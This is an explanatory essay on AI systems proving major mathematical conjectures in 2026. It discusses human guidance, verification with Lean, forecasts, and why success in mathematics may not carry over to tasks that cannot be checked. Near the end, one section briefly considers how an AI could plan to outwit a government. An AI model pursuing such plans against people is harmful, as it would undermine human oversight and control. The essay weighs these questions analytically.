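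Another is OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the claim that the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie within a fixed distance of the critical line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected any such proof to require them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

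The full Riemann proof uses far more of the existing literature. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein's guide now includes a census of the published results that the Lean code uses.

Nuccio's remark could support either side. Sceptics can point out that mathematicians supplied the parts and that the model learned them from its training data. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that AI succeeds in mathematics because people spent centuries rebuilding their theories into a standard form, which the models then learned from. But no person had put these parts together, and there are many possible combinations. A thousand methods form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Trying one pair a day would take a mathematician almost 1,400 years.

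In October, Gasarch (2026) joked in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, unlike most mathematicians. He added, more seriously, that AI does combine known ideas, that this isn't a problem, and that current models probably can't come up with new ones. He wondered what would happen if, within ten years, AI finished all the mathematics that known techniques can reach, and whether people would by then have lost the ability to find new ideas.

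### A new code in the Unique Games proof

The best evidence of a new construction comes from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes texts from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code here is a long, redundant record of a choice, which gives a checker who reads only two entries a chance of detecting a fake. The long code, which researchers have used since the 1990s, can record the choice of one colour from a list. It is a table with an entry for every group of colours, stating whether the group contains the chosen one. A list of three colours needs eight entries, and a list of 20 needs more than a million.

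In a noise test, the checker picks a random group, gives each colour a 1 per cent chance of moving in or out, and compares the entries for the old and new groups. In a genuine table, the entries differ only when the chosen colour moves, which happens 1 per cent of the time. A forger might record whether each group contains more than half the colours. If there are many colours, the entries in that table differ about 6 per cent of the time, so repeated tests would expose it.

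A later version, the short code, saves space by keeping only some of the entries. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's code is neither of these and called it "some crazy recursive construction", meaning it builds larger versions from smaller ones.

She wrote her messages the night OpenAI released the proof, so they are a first impression, and she needed AI help to read the proof. Someone may still recognise the code as a known object in another form. But she knew the earlier attempts well, so her opinion deserves more weight than Gasarch's general remark. She also suspects that a proof using a more natural code exists, so the new construction may be unnecessary.

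People were also making progress on the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result while the AI proof was still a rumour.

The central step in the Riemann proof is harder to classify. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, the long chain of theta lifts that imitates a repeated zero. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method were well known, but mathematicians had not used such chains for this purpose. Whether the chain is a new concept will depend on whether people can use it elsewhere.

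In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede would not call the Lean code a proof, because they think a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Even by that definition, the theorem is still true and its derivation was not in the training data. Their objection matters more for the claim that the model invented a concept, since a concept is of little use to mathematicians who can't understand it.

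### Guidance, prompts and repeated attempts

The amount of human help varied greatly.

| Result in 2026 | How the models worked | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| More zeta zeros on the critical line (August) | 60 copies of Claude tried different approaches and checked the work | The problem and encouragement |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | The problem; what else is in dispute |
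| OpenAI's October release | Usually one agent with one prompt | About 4,000 problems and the prompts |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Months of repeated work with one mathematician | A starting analogy and expert guidance |

The August result came from Anthropic's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude raised the proven share of nontrivial zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. According to TechSpot, people gave the model no detailed mathematical guidance and mostly told it to "believe in itself" and "keep going". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

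Three months later, Claude and Alpöge produced the full proof together, with Alpöge giving expert guidance. He says he noticed an analogy with a simpler setting and steered the work towards it, and that Claude outpaced him near the end. He also recognised a useful form of Stepanov's method in one of the arguments OpenAI had released in October. The two attempts suggest that his guidance mattered, but the comparison is rough because Claude may have improved between August and November.

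Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the proof, so he could not have written it alone, and Claude had not produced it when given only encouragement. It is fairest to call the proof a joint discovery. Alpöge chose the direction, Claude did most of the technical work, and both relied on earlier mathematicians.

Models deserve a larger share of the credit for the October release. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so most required a general argument rather than a search for one exception.

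However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much mathematics the other prompts contained. The model also produced only 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9 per cent, and only 63 per cent of those were full solutions. It therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems.

Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem per attempt, 300 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one proof. This is a real ability, since no number of attempts would help if the chance were zero. But it differs from the ability of a mathematician who usually gets a problem right, and it is useful only if someone can tell correct proofs from wrong ones.

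### Why mathematics may be a special case

In mathematics, Lean can check which proofs are correct, so a laboratory can let a model fail hundreds of times and keep the one success. The Decoder describes this pattern in AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that solved nine Erdős problems. Success rates on the harder problems were low but rose when the researchers paid to run more agents. The successes were concentrated in areas where Lean's library is well developed.

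The same check helps during reinforcement learning, because it lets a model practise on problems that no person has solved. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became so important to mathematicians because no other method of checking intuitions worked on a large scale. A model with many unreliable intuitions benefits from proof even more than a person does.

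Go has a similar advantage, because its rules determine the winner of each game. The program AlphaGo had learned from millions of games against itself when it played Lee Sedol in 2016, and its "Move 37" in that match surprised expert commentators. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37".

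Attempts in mathematics also take few resources, since they need no laboratory or volunteers. The definitions contain all the information a solver needs. A chemist, by contrast, has to make a promising molecule and test it, and thinking cannot entirely replace that step.

A solver can also succeed on a conjecture in two ways, by proving it or disproving it. OpenAI's model got credit for refuting Erdős's conjecture and would also have got credit for proving it. But someone looking for a fast attack on Bitcoin's curve can succeed only if one exists.

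Even so, a formal checker is only part of the explanation. Only 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, so OpenAI or its model had to choose the others by less reliable means. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October people had found mistakes serious enough for OpenAI to withdraw three proofs and repair 14. That is less than 5 per cent of the total, though few people had read most of the papers by then. If the error rate stays low, models can judge a difficult argument fairly well without Lean.

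### Tasks without a reliable check

Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experts had preferred. The best model did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

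The test has only 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 times in 100, so even the best model's result could be luck, and the newer models' results are weak evidence that they got worse. But if the great improvement in mathematics over those months had carried over to judging proposals, some of the newer models should have done clearly better than chance.

Suppose one proposal out of 128 is excellent, and a judge tries to find it with a knockout tournament. The excellent proposal has to win seven comparisons in a row. If the judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the proposal wins the tournament about 3 per cent of the time. If the judge is right 77 per cent of the time, this rises to 16 per cent. If one of 128 attempted proofs were correct, Lean would identify it every time. Generating more ideas is much less useful with a weak judge, because the best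 one is likely to be eliminated.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. On a scale where that standard is 100 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

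On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. A model that does this can't fix the other faults by checking its own work, because it will often choose the weaker version.

One organisation set both the tasks and the standards, and a score of 82 per cent is not poor. Two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But the results fit the explanation that models do best where an external check can reliably distinguish good work from bad. Models may also be weak at these tasks simply because developers have put less effort into training them for such work, in which case they could improve quickly.

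### From theorems to other powers

People who worry about superintelligence often imagine powers far beyond mathematics, such as curing most diseases or outwitting governments. The proofs of 2026 seem to make these more believable. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Sceptics doubted that AI could solve a Millennium problem, because the best experts had failed for decades and the training data contained no solution.
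2. AI has now helped solve two of them.
3. People doubt that AI will gain other great powers for the same reasons.
4. So those doubts are probably wrong too.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) supports the first step by recalling that, 20 years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving the Clay problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He objects to people who now say AI can obviously do this and name some other feat as the real test. His complaint is fair. Anyone who doubted AI mainly because they thought a machine can't have an original idea should have changed their mind about much more than mathematics after the evidence of 2026.

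The second step is true, but it does not describe a machine working alone, because Alpöge had a part in the Riemann proof. The third step is the weakest, because people doubt other powers for several different reasons.

| Task | Is all the needed information available? | How long does it take to check an attempt? | Must a solution exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle a conjecture | Yes | Hours in Lean | Usually, as a proof or a disproof |
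| Find a fast attack on secp256k1 | Yes | Minutes, on a smaller curve | No |
| Find a security flaw in a public program | Yes | Minutes | No, but most large programs have some |
| Find a drug for a disease | No | Years | No |
| Forecast the weather on a day next year | No | Up to two years | No |
| Read a message under a one-time pad | No | No check is possible | No |

The proofs are good evidence about the second and third tasks, which resemble mathematics in most respects. They provide little evidence about weather prediction and none about breaking a one-time pad, where the obstacle is missing information.

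Drug development is an intermediate case. Suppose finding a candidate drug takes two years and testing it takes eight. An AI that finds candidates a hundred times faster reduces the total from ten years to slightly more than eight. It could help more by finding candidates that fail less often, or by predicting some results well enough to skip a trial. But a medical researcher who doubts that AI will cure most diseases within five years may be thinking of how long trials take, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not remove that reason for doubt.

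Whether an AI could outwit a government is even harder to assess. Success would depend on secret information and on how people react, and a failed attempt would warn them. But the AI would only need a plan good enough to succeed, not a proof that it was the best one. The proofs show that models can carry out very long chains of reasoning, which would help with planning. However, mathematical definitions stay fixed while a model works, so the proofs don't show how well it could plan against people who react to what it does.

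The argument would be stronger if skill in mathematics reliably came with skill in everything else, but the results from TASTE and Epoch AI suggest that it carries over much less to work that can't be checked quickly. Laboratories build general models rather than separate theorem provers, and these models are also good at programming and finding software flaws, but that work can be checked quickly too.

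### What forecasters expected

The earliest well-known forecast was too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. More recent forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. Two of the forecasts below come from surveys of AI researchers: *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Another comes from the prediction platform Hypermind, where forecasters competed for prizes. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the Hypermind forecasts with the outcome.

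| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | An important new theorem within 10 years | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Theorems fit for top journals in about 43 years | AI proved theorems of that standard within 10 years, though people had posed the conjectures |
| Hypermind, 2021 | A score of 12.7% on the MATH test by mid-2022 | 50.3% |
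| AI researchers, 2023 | A Millennium problem or something similar in 27 years | About 3 years |
| Gasarch, January 2026 | A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in 10 to 20 years | About 9 months |

The survey figures are the researchers' typical estimates of when AI would have an even chance of doing the task. An early result does not by itself prove such an estimate wrong, but the typical 2023 estimate for a Millennium problem was about nine times as long as the actual wait. Specialists were also surprised when they knew much more about the current state of the problem. In August 2026, Scientific American judged that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. That judgment may have been right about the result the magazine was reporting, but the proof appeared three months later.

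Gasarch had also been too optimistic in 2006, when he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. People would have had to find that proof without AI, so his record suggests that he overestimated how quickly they would solve the problem and later underestimated AI.

It would be a mistake to shorten every AI forecast by the same factor. Executives at several companies promised driverless cars by about 2020, and most of those promises failed. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also thought it would take 17 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to wire a new house. If that forecast had also been nine times too long, robots would have been able to do this by late 2025, but none could.
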